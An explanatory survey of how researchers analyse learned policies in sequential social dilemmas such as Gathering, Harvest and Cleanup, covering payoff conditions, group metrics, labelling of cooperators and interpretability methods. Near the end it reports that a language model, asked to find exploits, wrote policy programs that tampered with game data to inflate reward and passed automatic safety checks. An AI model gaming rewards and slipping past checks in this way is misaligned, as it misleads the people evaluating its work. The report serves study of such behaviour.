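# Methods for analysing learned policies in sequential social dilemmas

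## What is a sequential social dilemma?

A social dilemma is a situation in which a group does better if its members cooperate than if none do, but each member has some reason not to. In a shared fishery, for example, every fisher gains from a larger catch today, but all of them lose if the stock collapses. A *sequential* social dilemma is a game with this structure that runs over many steps, so cooperating takes a series of actions rather than a single choice.

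Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* to study agents that learn by reinforcement learning, adjusting their behaviour by trial and error to collect more reward. The learned behaviour is encoded in the weights of a neural network rather than written by hand, so the people who trained the network have to run experiments to find out what the agent does. Researchers still use these games. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), for example, uses them to study how an agent that learns only from its own reward can sustain cooperation and still resist exploitation.

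### The dilemma in a single move

The simplest social dilemma is a matrix game. Two players each choose once, at the same time, between two actions, cooperate and defect, and a table gives the payoffs. If the players are interchangeable, four numbers fill the table:

- R (reward) goes to each player when both cooperate.
- P (punishment) goes to each player when both defect.
- S (sucker) goes to a player who cooperates with a defector.
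- T (temptation) goes to a player who defects on a cooperator.

The game is a social dilemma when the four numbers satisfy what Leibo and colleagues call the social dilemma inequalities:

1. R > P. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S. Cooperating with a cooperator beats cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S. Mutual cooperation beats an even chance of being the exploiter or the victim.
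4. T > R, or P > S, or both. There is a motive to defect. If T > R the motive is greed, and if P > S it is fear.

Without the condition 2R > T + S, two players who met repeatedly could do at least as well by taking turns exploiting each other as by both cooperating, and it would no longer be clear that "cooperate" was the right name for that action.

Three matrix games cover the possible combinations of greed and fear. These are the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use:

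| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does: 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. In Chicken, defecting against a cooperator also scores 4 instead of 3, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, so a player facing a defector does better to cooperate and get 1 than to defect and get 0. In Stag Hunt, a player who is sure the partner will cooperate has no reason to defect, since mutual cooperation scores 4 and defecting scores 3. A player who is unsure may defect, because a lone cooperator gets nothing.

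### Many moves: Markov games and policies

Leibo and colleagues point out that matrix games omit several features of real dilemmas: they unfold over time, people cooperate to varying degrees, each side can often see what the other is starting to do, and nobody sees everything. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, put most emphasis on another omission: in a complex environment, an agent has to learn how to carry out a choice as well as which choice to make.

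Gathering, one of the two games in the 2017 paper, has all of these features. Two players move around a grid and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. A collected apple reappears after a fixed number of frames. Each player can also fire a beam in the direction it faces, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. A hit earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself while the rival is gone.

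Formally, Gathering is a Markov game. At each step, the game is in a state $s$, which consists of the positions of the players and apples, and every player picks an action. The state and the joint action determine each player's reward and the probabilities of the next state. The game is *partially observable* if player $i$ receives only an observation $o_i$ of the state. In Gathering, each player observes a window that extends 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side. A matrix game is a Markov game with only one state, which every player observes.

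A policy $\pi_i$ is player $i$'s rule for choosing actions. In the 2017 formulation it maps the current observation to a probability for each of eight actions: four steps, two rotations, firing and standing still. An agent with memory can also take account of what it saw earlier, which it needs if it is to respond to a partner's past conduct that has left no visible trace. The return is the total reward over an episode, and the expected return to player $i$ when all players follow the joint policy $\pi$ from state $s_0$ is

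$$V_i^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2\, r_{i,2} + \cdots\right]$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is player $i$'s reward at step $t$, and the expectation averages over the randomness in the game and in the policies. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The 2017 experiments used a default of 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counted about 37% as much as an immediate one.

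Two notions from game theory carry over directly. Write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except player $i$. A *best response* to $\pi_{-i}$ is a policy that gives player $i$ the highest possible expected return while the others keep theirs fixed. A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint policy in which every player is at a best response, so that for every player $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$

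$$V_i^{(\pi_i',\, \pi_{-i})}(s_0) \le V_i^{\pi}(s_0)$$

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) lists the equilibria of the three matrix games in which players don't randomise. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one, mutual defection. Chicken has two, each with one cooperator and one defector. Stag Hunt also has two, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. So an equilibrium can be bad for every player, and a group that has settled on defection in a Stag Hunt may be able to reach an equilibrium they all prefer by switching to cooperation together.

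A four-cell payoff table is small enough to check for equilibria by hand. In Gathering, the same check must cover every alternative policy, meaning every possible mapping from what the player sees to what it does. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general for Markov games whose rewards need not sum to zero. This difficulty is a large part of why analysts fall back on a reduced game, in which the players choose among only a few fixed policies.

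### Why cooperation belongs to a policy

None of the eight actions in Gathering is "cooperate". Stepping left is neutral, and firing the beam once is only weak evidence of aggression. During training, the 2017 agents acted at random on a share of steps that fell to one in ten. Even at that final rate, an agent with no tendency to attack would have fired about once in 80 steps. Peaceful and aggressive players differ in how often they fire over a long stretch of play.

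Very different sequences of moves can also amount to the same kind of cooperation. In Wolfpack, the other game in the 2017 paper, two wolves hunt a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set distance (the capture radius) receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Leibo and colleagues saw two cooperative policies emerge. In one, the wolves found each other first and then hunted together. In the other, a wolf found the prey and waited beside it for its partner. This waiting counts as cooperation only because of what the wolf does afterwards.

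The formal definition therefore starts from sets of policies. Leibo and colleagues define a two-player sequential social dilemma as a triple $(\mathcal{M}, \Pi^C, \Pi^D)$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is a Markov game and $\Pi^C$ and $\Pi^D$ are two sets of policies, with no member in common, that count as cooperation and defection. Take a policy $\pi^C$ from the cooperative set and $\pi^D$ from the defecting one. Player 1's expected returns then supply the four payoffs:

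$$R = V_1^{(\pi^C,\pi^C)}, \quad P = V_1^{(\pi^D,\pi^D)}, \quad S = V_1^{(\pi^C,\pi^D)}, \quad T = V_1^{(\pi^D,\pi^C)}$$

The game is a sequential social dilemma if there are states from which these four numbers satisfy the same inequalities as before. In Gathering, greed is the temptation to remove the rival and take every apple. Fear is the motive to fire because the rival may be aggressive. A player who never fires at an aggressive rival gets no apples, while two aggressive players keep removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples.

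This definition makes a game a dilemma only relative to the chosen sets of cooperative and defecting policies, so the same map can qualify as a dilemma with one pair of sets and not with another. Most behaviour lies between clear cooperation and clear defection, so the two sets need not cover all policies, and the researcher has to decide where each set begins. Leibo and colleagues do not specify whether the inequalities must hold for every pair of policies from the two sets or only for some pair; in their experiments they sample many pairs and average. The definition also assumes that the players are interchangeable. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) drops that assumption by stating the conditions separately for each player, so each player must, for example, prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Hughes and colleagues extend the definition to larger groups.

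### Harvest and Cleanup

Two games for larger groups recur in the literature. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first, Harvest, also known as the commons game. Players collect apples worth 1 each, and apples regrow faster when more of them remain nearby. In the original version, the chance of regrowth per step is 0.1 with more than four apples within two squares, 0.05 with three or four, 0.01 with one or two, and zero with none. A patch stripped bare therefore stays bare until the episode ends. Each player gains by picking quickly, but the group gains if everyone holds back, especially when several players crowd into the same patch. A player alone on the map has good reason to spare the last apple, but a player with others around has to assume that someone else will take it.

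In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but waste builds up in a river some distance away and slows their growth. Above a certain level of waste, no apples grow at all. Hughes and colleagues start each episode just above that level, so nobody can earn anything until at least one player leaves the field and cleans the river. Cleaning brings no reward of its own, so once somebody is doing it, the others earn more by staying among the apples.

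Hughes and colleagues classify Harvest as a commons dilemma, in which individuals are tempted to deplete a shared resource, and Cleanup as a public goods dilemma, in which somebody has to give up reward to provide one. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) notes that every player in Harvest faces the same temptation, whereas in Cleanup the cleaners give up reward and everyone benefits. This makes individual conduct harder to judge in Cleanup. Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five players with an added aversion to earning more than others. In some of the successful groups, two players did most of the cleaning, so a player who never cleaned could belong to a group that was doing well.

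Harvest and Cleanup each have several versions, so results from different papers may not be comparable. With a single apple nearby, regrowth takes 100 steps on average in the original Harvest, 200 in the version of Hughes and colleagues, and 1,000 in the version in *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a suite of test games. The effect of the beam also differs. In the original Harvest, a hit removes a player for 25 steps and doesn't directly change anyone's score. Hughes and colleagues replaced removal with a fine in both games, so a hit lowers the shooter's score by 1 and the target's by 50. This difference matters because a fined player can keep eating apples, unlike a removed one.

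### Agents that learn independently

The early studies mostly used *independent learning*, in which each agent treats all the others as part of its environment. Leibo and colleagues gave each agent its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return to expect from each action. After an action $a$ in situation $s$ yields a reward $r_i$ and leads to situation $s'$, the agent computes a target $y$, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action $b$, and shifts its old estimate a little towards it:

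$$y = r_i + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(s', b), \qquad Q_i^{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(y - Q_i(s,a)\bigr)$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. The rule has no term for the partner, whose behaviour matters only through the rewards and situations that follow the agent's own actions. The agent does not reason about how the partner is learning. Independent learners do not always have separate networks. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) uses the term for agents that share one network and pool their experience, so each in effect trains alongside copies of itself.

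The standard proofs that a single agent's learning converges assume that the environment follows fixed rules. They don't apply to several independent learners, because each agent's environment changes as the others learn. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) concludes that independent learners may fail to converge, though they often do well enough in practice. This was acceptable for Leibo and colleagues, who aimed to describe what a given learning rule leads to, not to recommend one. But the end of a training run is not evidence that the agents have reached an equilibrium. Their policies may be best responses to each other, or the researcher may have stopped training while they were still changing.

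Independent deep reinforcement learners generally fail to cooperate in these games, as *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) reports from earlier work. Suppose five such learners have trained on Cleanup and the river is filthy. An analyst first needs to know what the agents do, such as whether any of them ever goes to the river and who gets the few apples. These observations don't show what incentives the agents face. Given how the other four behave, an agent might have earned less reward by cleaning, or it might have earned more but never learned to clean.

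The analyst also wants to know whether the agents would reach the same outcome with different partners, which matters just as much when the river is clean. Agapiou and colleagues write that agents that train together can become "increasingly overfit to one another's behavior", so a group that cooperates smoothly may succeed because of habits that only its members share. According to Du and colleagues, an agent that will meet strangers should cooperate with partners who reciprocate and resist those who try to exploit it, but five agents that have only met one another may never have had to do either.

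## What do agents' rewards leave out, and what is measured instead?

During training, researchers most often record each agent's return. When one agent learns alone in a fixed environment, a rising return means it is getting better at the task. With several learners this inference fails, because each agent's return also depends on what the others do. The return may rise because the agent plays better or because a rival has stopped firing at it. It may also fall while the agent improves, if the others are improving too.

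Different behaviour can also earn the same reward. *Beyond Rewards* (2022) gives the example of three agents that start at the centre of a map and earn reward by walking to any of three equally distant hills. The rewards don't show which hill each agent prefers, or whether the three split up. In Cleanup, total reward peaks at an intermediate number of cleaners. With too few, waste stops the apples growing, and with too many, the cleaning loses the group more reward than it gains. A group can therefore earn the same low total with too few cleaners or too many. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, calls this feedback aliasing.

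### Four measures of a group

Perolat and colleagues proposed four measures to describe what a group is doing in the commons game. Let $N$ be the number of agents, $H$ the number of steps in an episode, and $G_i$ the undiscounted sum of agent $i$'s rewards. Let $t_i$ be the average step at which agent $i$ receives a positive reward, and let $I_{i,t}$ be 1 if agent $i$ is out of the game at step $t$ after a hit, and 0 otherwise. Then

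$$\text{Efficiency} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_i G_i}{H}\right] \qquad \text{Equality} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |G_i - G_j|}{2N \sum_i G_i}$$

$$\text{Sustainability} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i\right] \qquad \text{Peace} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NH - \sum_i \sum_t I_{i,t}\right]}{H}$$

Efficiency is the group's total reward per step. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples, and peace is the average number of agents in play.

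Suppose twelve agents collect 600 apples in 1,000 steps. Efficiency is 0.6 however they divide the apples. Equality is 1 if each agent gets 50, and 1/12 if one agent gets them all. If the agents collect at a steady rate, sustainability is about 500 when the apples last all 1,000 steps and about 250 when the agents strip the map by step 500. If hits put agents out of the game 120 times, for 25 steps each, peace is 9 out of a possible 12.

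Each measure can mislead when read alone. Sustainability depends on when rewards arrive, not how many there are. In Gallego's experiments on Gathering, where apples return on a timer, a simple learning program scored 508 on sustainability and 0.77 on efficiency, while the best policies scored 503 and 4.59. Equality stays between 0 and 1 only if no agent's total reward is negative. In Cleanup, fines and cleaning costs can push totals below zero, and Gallego reports an average equality of −3.06 for one set of policies. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* describes a group in which everyone cleaned and nobody ate. The group lost reward overall but had a perfect equality score of 1.

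The peace metric is based on the time agents spend out of the game, so beam hits affect it only if they remove agents. In the version of Harvest where a hit imposes a fine and removes nobody, peace would stay at its maximum however often the agents fired.

### Three phases of learning in the commons

Perolat and colleagues first trained one agent alone on a small map. It learned a near-optimal policy that harvested sustainably. An agent using this learning rule can therefore learn restraint when no other agent is there to take the apples it spares.

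They then trained twelve independent learners together on a large open map and tracked the four measures throughout. The group went through three phases, which the paper calls naivety, tragedy and maturity.

The naive phase lasted until about episode 900. The agents started by moving at random and collecting any apples they came across. Because they harvested so poorly, plenty of apples regrew, and efficiency was already close to its peak. The agents then learned to head for dense patches of apples. They also found no benefit in firing the beam and soon stopped, so peace rose. Sustainability had begun to fall, but the stock of apples was still healthy.

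Around episode 900, the agents became good enough at harvesting to outpace regrowth, and sustainability and efficiency both fell sharply. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had at the start, when they acted at random. In a recording from this phase, the agents have stripped the map of apples about halfway through the episode, and no more can grow.

Efficiency and sustainability began to recover around episode 1500. By then apples were so scarce that an agent could gain by hitting a rival and taking the apples the rival would have eaten. The agents first learned to do this when apples were scarce, and later did it even when apples were more plentiful. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels.

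Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to widespread firing of the beam, which keeps some agents out of the game at any moment and gives the apples time to regrow. In this explanation, no agent had to learn restraint. When they repeated the training with the beam disabled, final sustainability was considerably lower, and the agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended. This comparison shows that the recovery depended on the beam, but it doesn't show how. The beam also lets an agent keep others away from a patch, and disabling it removes both effects.

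The efficiency curve alone would show a dip followed by a return to roughly the starting level. Readers could not tell from it that the agents wandered harmlessly in the first episodes but harvested skilfully and aggressively in the last.

### A territory found from positions

Perolat and colleagues tested whether agents would use the beam to keep others out by running a version in which only one of the twelve could fire. They plotted each agent's return against the variance of its position, a measure of how widely it roamed. Across repeated runs, the armed agents stayed in a smaller part of the map than the unarmed ones and collected more apples.

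Two further observations suggest that agents with a small range and a high return were defending a territory, rather than simply settling in a rich patch. The agents with this pattern were the ones with the beam, and in a recorded episode one of them used it to keep the others out of a corner. The armed agent generally kept the stock inside its territory healthy, while the other eleven depleted the rest of the map.

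The researchers then armed all twelve agents and varied the walls. Rewards were more unequal on maps where walls enclosed each region and left a single entrance, which one agent could guard, than on maps with several entrances or no inner walls. The equality measure was calculated within an episode, so it could not show whether the same agent earned the most every time. To check this, the researchers tracked the later rewards of the agent that had done best in the first 1,000 episodes. Its advantage eventually faded on the basic single-entrance map, but when one of the four regions had denser apples, the other agents never caught up.

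### Counts made for one game

Position matters in Harvest because an agent can defend land. In Cleanup, the obvious thing to measure is how much each agent cleans. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) counted cleaning actions in a two-player version where the cleaning beam failed half the time. It also applied an equality formula to the agents' labour instead of their rewards, with $N-1$ in place of $N$ so that the lowest possible score is 0. A score of 0 means one agent did all the cleaning, and 1 means both did the same amount.

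| What the agents learned from | Efficiency | Cleaning actions per step, both agents | Evenness of cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Average reward of the pair | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Own reward with an aversion to inequality | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

The second and fourth groups cleaned almost the same amount in total, but in the second group one agent did all the cleaning in all ten runs. The same was true of agents that learned only from their own reward. The inequality-averse agents had fairly equal rewards (0.60), mainly because the free rider left some apples for the cleaner. An analyst who looked only at the equality of rewards would have wrongly concluded that they shared the cleaning.

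Counts of labour still need interpretation, because an agent that doesn't clean may be exploiting the cleaners or doing a different part of a shared job. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, faced this problem with language models as the players. They put five copies of the same model into a version of Cleanup with hidden rules and let them play five trials on the same map. If $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the waste removed, the effective number of cleaners is

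$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

This measure equals 5 if all five agents clean equally and 1 if one agent does all the cleaning. It fell from trial to trial for nearly every model. Guo and colleagues used the total amount of cleaning to tell specialisation from free-riding. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept total cleaning and returns high as fewer agents did the work. Teams of GPT-6-Sol and three other models cleaned less in later trials and earned less.

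Harvest has a simpler measure, which is the step at which an agent eats the last apple. No team made its apples last for a full trial, though the Claude Opus 5.5 teams came much closer than the others.

Guo and colleagues also read the notes that language models write, looking for the reasons behind their behaviour. After a successful trial, one agent wrote, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." The agent carries its end-of-trial notes into the next trial, so they can influence what it does. Because a note is the model's own account of its conduct, it is stronger evidence when the counts change in the direction it describes, as they did here.

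### Replaying episodes

An analyst has to know in advance what to count, but watching recorded episodes can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to measure. It can also explain a puzzling number, as the recording of the armed agent in its corner did. But researchers usually show only a few episodes they consider typical, and a viewer can't tell from those how common the behaviour is. Watching also takes time, and the viewer may read intentions into movements that have simpler causes.

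*Beyond Rewards* automates part of the work by clustering similar recorded trajectories, both for each agent and for all the agents together. In the three-hill example, the clusters show that one agent behaved the same way in two training runs while the other two agents changed. An analyst still has to watch the trajectories in a cluster to say what they have in common.

### Looking inside the network

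Measures and replays describe what a policy did in the situations that arose. Researchers can examine the network to find out what information the policy uses. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output; a saliency map, for example, highlights the pixels that most affected an action. Probing trains a small additional model to predict a fact, such as a partner's position, from the network's internal activity.

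Few researchers have applied these methods to sequential social dilemmas. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) calls interpretability "anecdotal" in multi-agent deep reinforcement learning as a whole.

Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, applied attribution to Harvest, but to whole agents and not to parts of a network. They estimated each agent's Shapley value, its average contribution to the group's reward. If $v(C)$ is the total reward when only the agents in set $C$ take part, and there are $n$ agents in all, the Shapley value of agent $i$ is

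$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr)$$

The sum is over every set of agents that excludes $i$. Each term is the change in reward when $i$ joins the set, weighted so that the sum is an average over all the orders in which the group could assemble. The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of agents, so 1,000 sets were sampled for each agent.

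Five of the six agents had similar values, and the sixth had a value near zero. In replays, the sixth wandered without harvesting and sometimes bumped into the edge of the map. When the researchers removed it, the group's reward stayed at about 450, so the method had correctly identified an idle agent. However, the values depended on what replaced an absent agent. They differed by an average of 73 units of reward between a replacement that did nothing and one that acted at random.

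Heuillet and colleagues also read the other five agents' similar Shapley values as a sign of cooperation, but agents that contribute equally may all be overharvesting. In Wei and colleagues' experiments on Harvest, two agents that learned only from their own rewards ended up almost perfectly equal (0.99) while they ran down the stock. A Shapley value also can't explain a particular action or episode because, as Heuillet and colleagues point out, it is an average over many games.

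The thesis *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) comes closest to studying what a network represents in one of these games. Its agents have a "concept bottleneck", meaning that the network first estimates quantities that a person can name, such as the nearest pollution or the direction a partner is facing, and then chooses an action from those estimates. The experimenter can therefore overwrite one estimate and see how play changes, which an ordinary network doesn't allow.

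In the Melting Pot version of Cleanup, overwriting estimates made the rewards of Agents 1 and 2 rise and fall together because the two agents collided, not because they were coordinating. A finer analysis, which looked at how pairs of interventions were related, found no link between the two agents. Agent 1 was free-riding on Agent 4, which kept leaving the apples to clean the river. Agent 1 used its estimates of the pollution and of the direction Agent 4 was facing to time its run to the apples that then appeared where Agent 4 had been. When either estimate was wrong, Agent 1 collided with Agent 2.

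This is much more than a count of cleaning actions could have shown, but the method requires agents built with the bottleneck from the start and can only test concepts that the designer listed. In a cooking game from the same thesis, agents coordinated by watching which way their partner was facing. New agents trained without that concept relied on whether the partner was holding soup.

Studies that probe an ordinary trained network in Gathering, Harvest or Cleanup are hard to find, but work on other tasks suggests what such a study would need. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a single agent that moves boxes around a grid, and found internal activity that corresponded to the agent's planned route. Altering that activity made the agent take a different route in 90 to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% when the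 activity was altered in randomly chosen directions. Redirecting the boxes succeeded less often, in 56 to 81% of attempts.

The second step matters because a probe can find information that the network never uses. Decoding a partner's past aggression from an agent's memory, for example, would not by itself show that the agent retaliates. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that in games with several players, the experimenter has to let play continue after the alteration, because one changed action changes what everybody sees and does next.

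Saliency maps require the same caution. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) examined claims that researchers had based on such maps, for example that a Ms. Pac-Man agent stayed in one area because it had noticed ghosts in another. As its title suggests, the maps are more useful for forming explanations than for confirming them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found only two earlier studies that had analysed saliency maps systematically.

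### Policies written as programs

Gallego used short Python programs as policies instead of networks, and asked language models to write them for Gathering and Cleanup. Ten agents ran the same program, and the model then revised it three times based on the results. In some runs the model saw only the average reward between revisions, and in others it also saw the four social measures.

In Gathering, a program written with the social measures gave each agent the cells it could reach first and never fired the beam. One written from reward alone divided the map into vertical strips and added combat rules to finish off a rival that had already been hit, chase wounded rivals within eight squares, and flee after being hit. This difference in conduct is clear from the code but barely shows in average efficiency, which was 3.53 and 3.47 in the two conditions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 4.59 and 4.58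 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The Cleanup programs differed in how they assigned agents to clean. In a program written from reward alone, four of the ten agents started cleaning at fixed pollution levels and the other six never cleaned. One written with the social measures assigned more cleaners as pollution rose. Adding these measures had a large effect on results in this game, with Gemini's average efficiency rising from 1.79 to 2.75.

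Programs also show how a group divides a burden over time. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, a second AI system redesigned the instructions and tools given to the model that wrote the policies. The resulting Cleanup programs made certain agents clean permanently when the goal was the highest total reward, but most rotated the duty when the goal was to raise the reward of the worst-off agent. When Gemini wrote the policies, efficiency was almost identical under the two goals (3.20 and 3.16), but the worst-off agent's average reward was −211 under the first and 290 under the second.

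*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* notes that the rotation does not solve the social dilemma, because one program controls every agent and no agent can choose to skip its turn while the others continue. This removes the individual incentive to defect and leaves a scheduling problem. The programs also have access to the full state of the game, unlike the neural agents in the earlier studies. They show what a good joint plan looks like, but not whether agents that learn separately would find it or keep to it.

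Reading the code can expose cheating that isn't visible in the scores. Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, and it wrote five programs that tampered with the game's data, for example by moving an agent directly onto apples. All five passed the automatic safety checks. Such attacks multiplied reward by as much as 59 and improved the social measures too.

Each player can also have its own readable policy. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each player submits a program for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma or a simple grid game, and each program can read its opponent's code before play begins. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses a language model to write programs as best responses to the other players' policies. With separate programs, a player can again gain by defecting while the others cooperate, and an analyst can check for this by reading the code.

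## How is a policy labelled cooperative or defecting?

To apply the definition of a sequential social dilemma, a researcher has to decide which trained policies count as cooperative and which as defecting. When the policies are short programs, the researcher may be able to tell by reading the code. Researchers label neural network policies either by measuring what they do or by considering how they were produced.

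### Cut-offs on measured behaviour

Leibo and colleagues propose computing a behaviour metric $m(\pi)$ for each policy and setting two cut-offs, $m_C$ and a higher value $m_D$. If the metric measures aggression, a policy cooperates when $m(\pi) < m_C$ and defects when $m(\pi) > m_D$. Policies in between get no label, such as one that fires 0.05 times per step when the cut-offs are 0.02 and 0.08. The gap keeps a small measurement error from changing a policy's label from cooperative to defecting. But payoffs computed from the labelled policies describe only the two extremes, even if most trained policies lie in the middle.

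In Gathering, the metric is the number of times an agent fires its beam, divided by the number of steps in which both agents are in play. A successful attacker spends much of the episode alone, so dividing by all steps would understate how often it fires when it has a target. For example, if an agent fires 30 times in 1,000 steps and its rival is out of the game for 600 of them, its rate is 0.075 per step of shared play, but only 0.03 over the whole episode. If random exploration stays on during measurement, the cut-offs also have to allow for stray shots.

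In Wolfpack, the metric is two minus the average number of wolves within the capture radius when the prey is caught. It equals 0 if both wolves are always there and 1 if every capture is solitary. Leibo and colleagues found more wolves per capture when the radius was larger, and took this as a sign of more cooperation. Part of the increase could occur without any change in behaviour, because a wider radius includes more wolves that happened to be nearby.

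Some researchers use a single cut-off, with no middle category. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports an experiment in which 120 people played Cleanup in groups of five. The researchers separated cooperators from defectors with the Jenks method, which places the cut-off so that scores within each category are as similar as possible. Players who cleaned for at least 76 steps of a 2,000-step episode counted as cooperators and the rest as defectors, so a single step could change a player's label. An automatic rule stops researchers from adjusting the cut-off until they get the result they want, but the Jenks method will divide any data with some spread, even if there aren't two distinct kinds of player. The labels also applied to one episode at a time, so the same person could be a cooperator in one and a defector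 in the next.

### Labels from training conditions

Leibo and colleagues define the cooperative and defecting sets by cut-offs, but in their experiments they labelled policies by their training conditions. For Gathering, the cooperative policies came from environments where apples were plentiful or a hit removed a player only briefly, and the defecting policies from environments where apples were scarce and removal lasted longer. For Wolfpack, cooperators had trained with a large capture radius and a large bonus for hunting together, and defectors with small ones.

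This avoids choosing cut-offs, and the measured behaviour supported the labels on average, since agents from the harsher Gathering environments fired more after 40 million training steps. But agents with larger networks also fired more than agents with smaller ones, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. Agents that gave less weight to future rewards fired less. An agent with a small network trained amid scarcity might therefore fire fairly rarely and still be labelled defecting, unless someone checks its firing rate.

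Playing the two kinds of policy against each other creates another problem, because they trained in different versions of the game and at least one must play in a version it did not train in. If a peaceful agent trained on a plentiful map scores badly on a scarce one, the cause may be its restraint or the unfamiliar map.

### Labels from training rewards

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, kept the game fixed and changed what the agents learned from. They point out that redesigning the environment requires a good understanding of it in advance, as well as access to the game's code. In their method, agent $i$ learns from its own reward plus a share $a$ of its partner's:

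$$r_i' = r_i + a\, r_j$$

With $a = 0$, an agent learns only from its own reward, and with $a = 1$, it learns from the sum of both agents' rewards. For Gathering, Wang and colleagues set $a$ to 0 for defectors and 0.5 for cooperators.

Labelling a policy by its training reward can give the wrong label, because agents may not learn the behaviour that the reward was meant to produce. When two agents share a reward, one can do nothing and still benefit from the other's work. This happened in Wei and colleagues' Cleanup experiments, where one agent never cleaned, although both counted as cooperators by their training reward.

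Wang and colleagues worked around a similar problem in their own game, Apple-Pear. One agent prefers apples and the other prefers pears. An agent receives a reward of 1 for its preferred fruit and 0.5 for the other, and each move reduces its reward by 0.01. A cooperator leaves its partner's favourite fruit alone, while a defector takes any fruit whose reward exceeds the penalty for reaching it. The researchers trained both agents as a single learner on a weighted sum of their rewards. They avoided weights of 0 and 1 because an agent whose own reward had zero weight would stay away from fruit. They used equal weights to train cooperators, and weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to train a defector. The Apple-Pear defectors therefore learned partly from their partner's reward, unlike the agents labelled defectors in Gathering.

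### Forcing the behaviour

A more direct approach is to make the other behaviour impossible. Hughes and colleagues produced cooperators in Harvest by preventing some agents from picking apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they produced defectors by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the others a small group reward to encourage them to cooperate.

An agent that can't clean will free-ride, but it may behave differently from a selfish agent that can clean, which might go to the river if nobody else does and no apples are growing. The Cleanup cooperators had an incentive to clean but didn't have to, so labelling them cooperative still requires measuring how much they cleaned.

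In Harvest, the restraint came from the altered environment, where the agent could not take the last apples in a patch. It therefore had no need to learn to leave them, and might take every apple in a patch in the ordinary game. The label describes the agent and the restriction together, and is weak evidence of how the same network would behave without the restriction.

### Grades instead of labels

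Since cooperation comes in degrees, Wang and colleagues also built policies that lie between the extremes. At every step, the mixed policy chooses each action with a probability that is a weighted average of the probabilities under a cooperative policy $\pi^C$ and a defecting policy $\pi^D$:

$$\pi^{w} = w\,\pi^C + (1-w)\,\pi^D$$

The weight $w$, between 0 and 1, is the policy's degree of cooperation. It only ranks policies, so one with $w = 0.6$ is more cooperative than one with $w = 0.3$, but not twice as cooperative. The weight changes the chance of each action, and the consequences need not change in proportion. Suppose that in some situation the defecting policy fires with probability 0.5 and the cooperative policy never fires. The mixed policies then fire with probability 0.35 at $w = 0.3$ and 0.2 at $w = 0.6$, a ratio of less than two. Removing a rival in Gathering takes two hits,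 and the chance of firing twice in a row is about 12% at $w = 0.3$ and 4% at $w = 0.6$, a ratio of about three.

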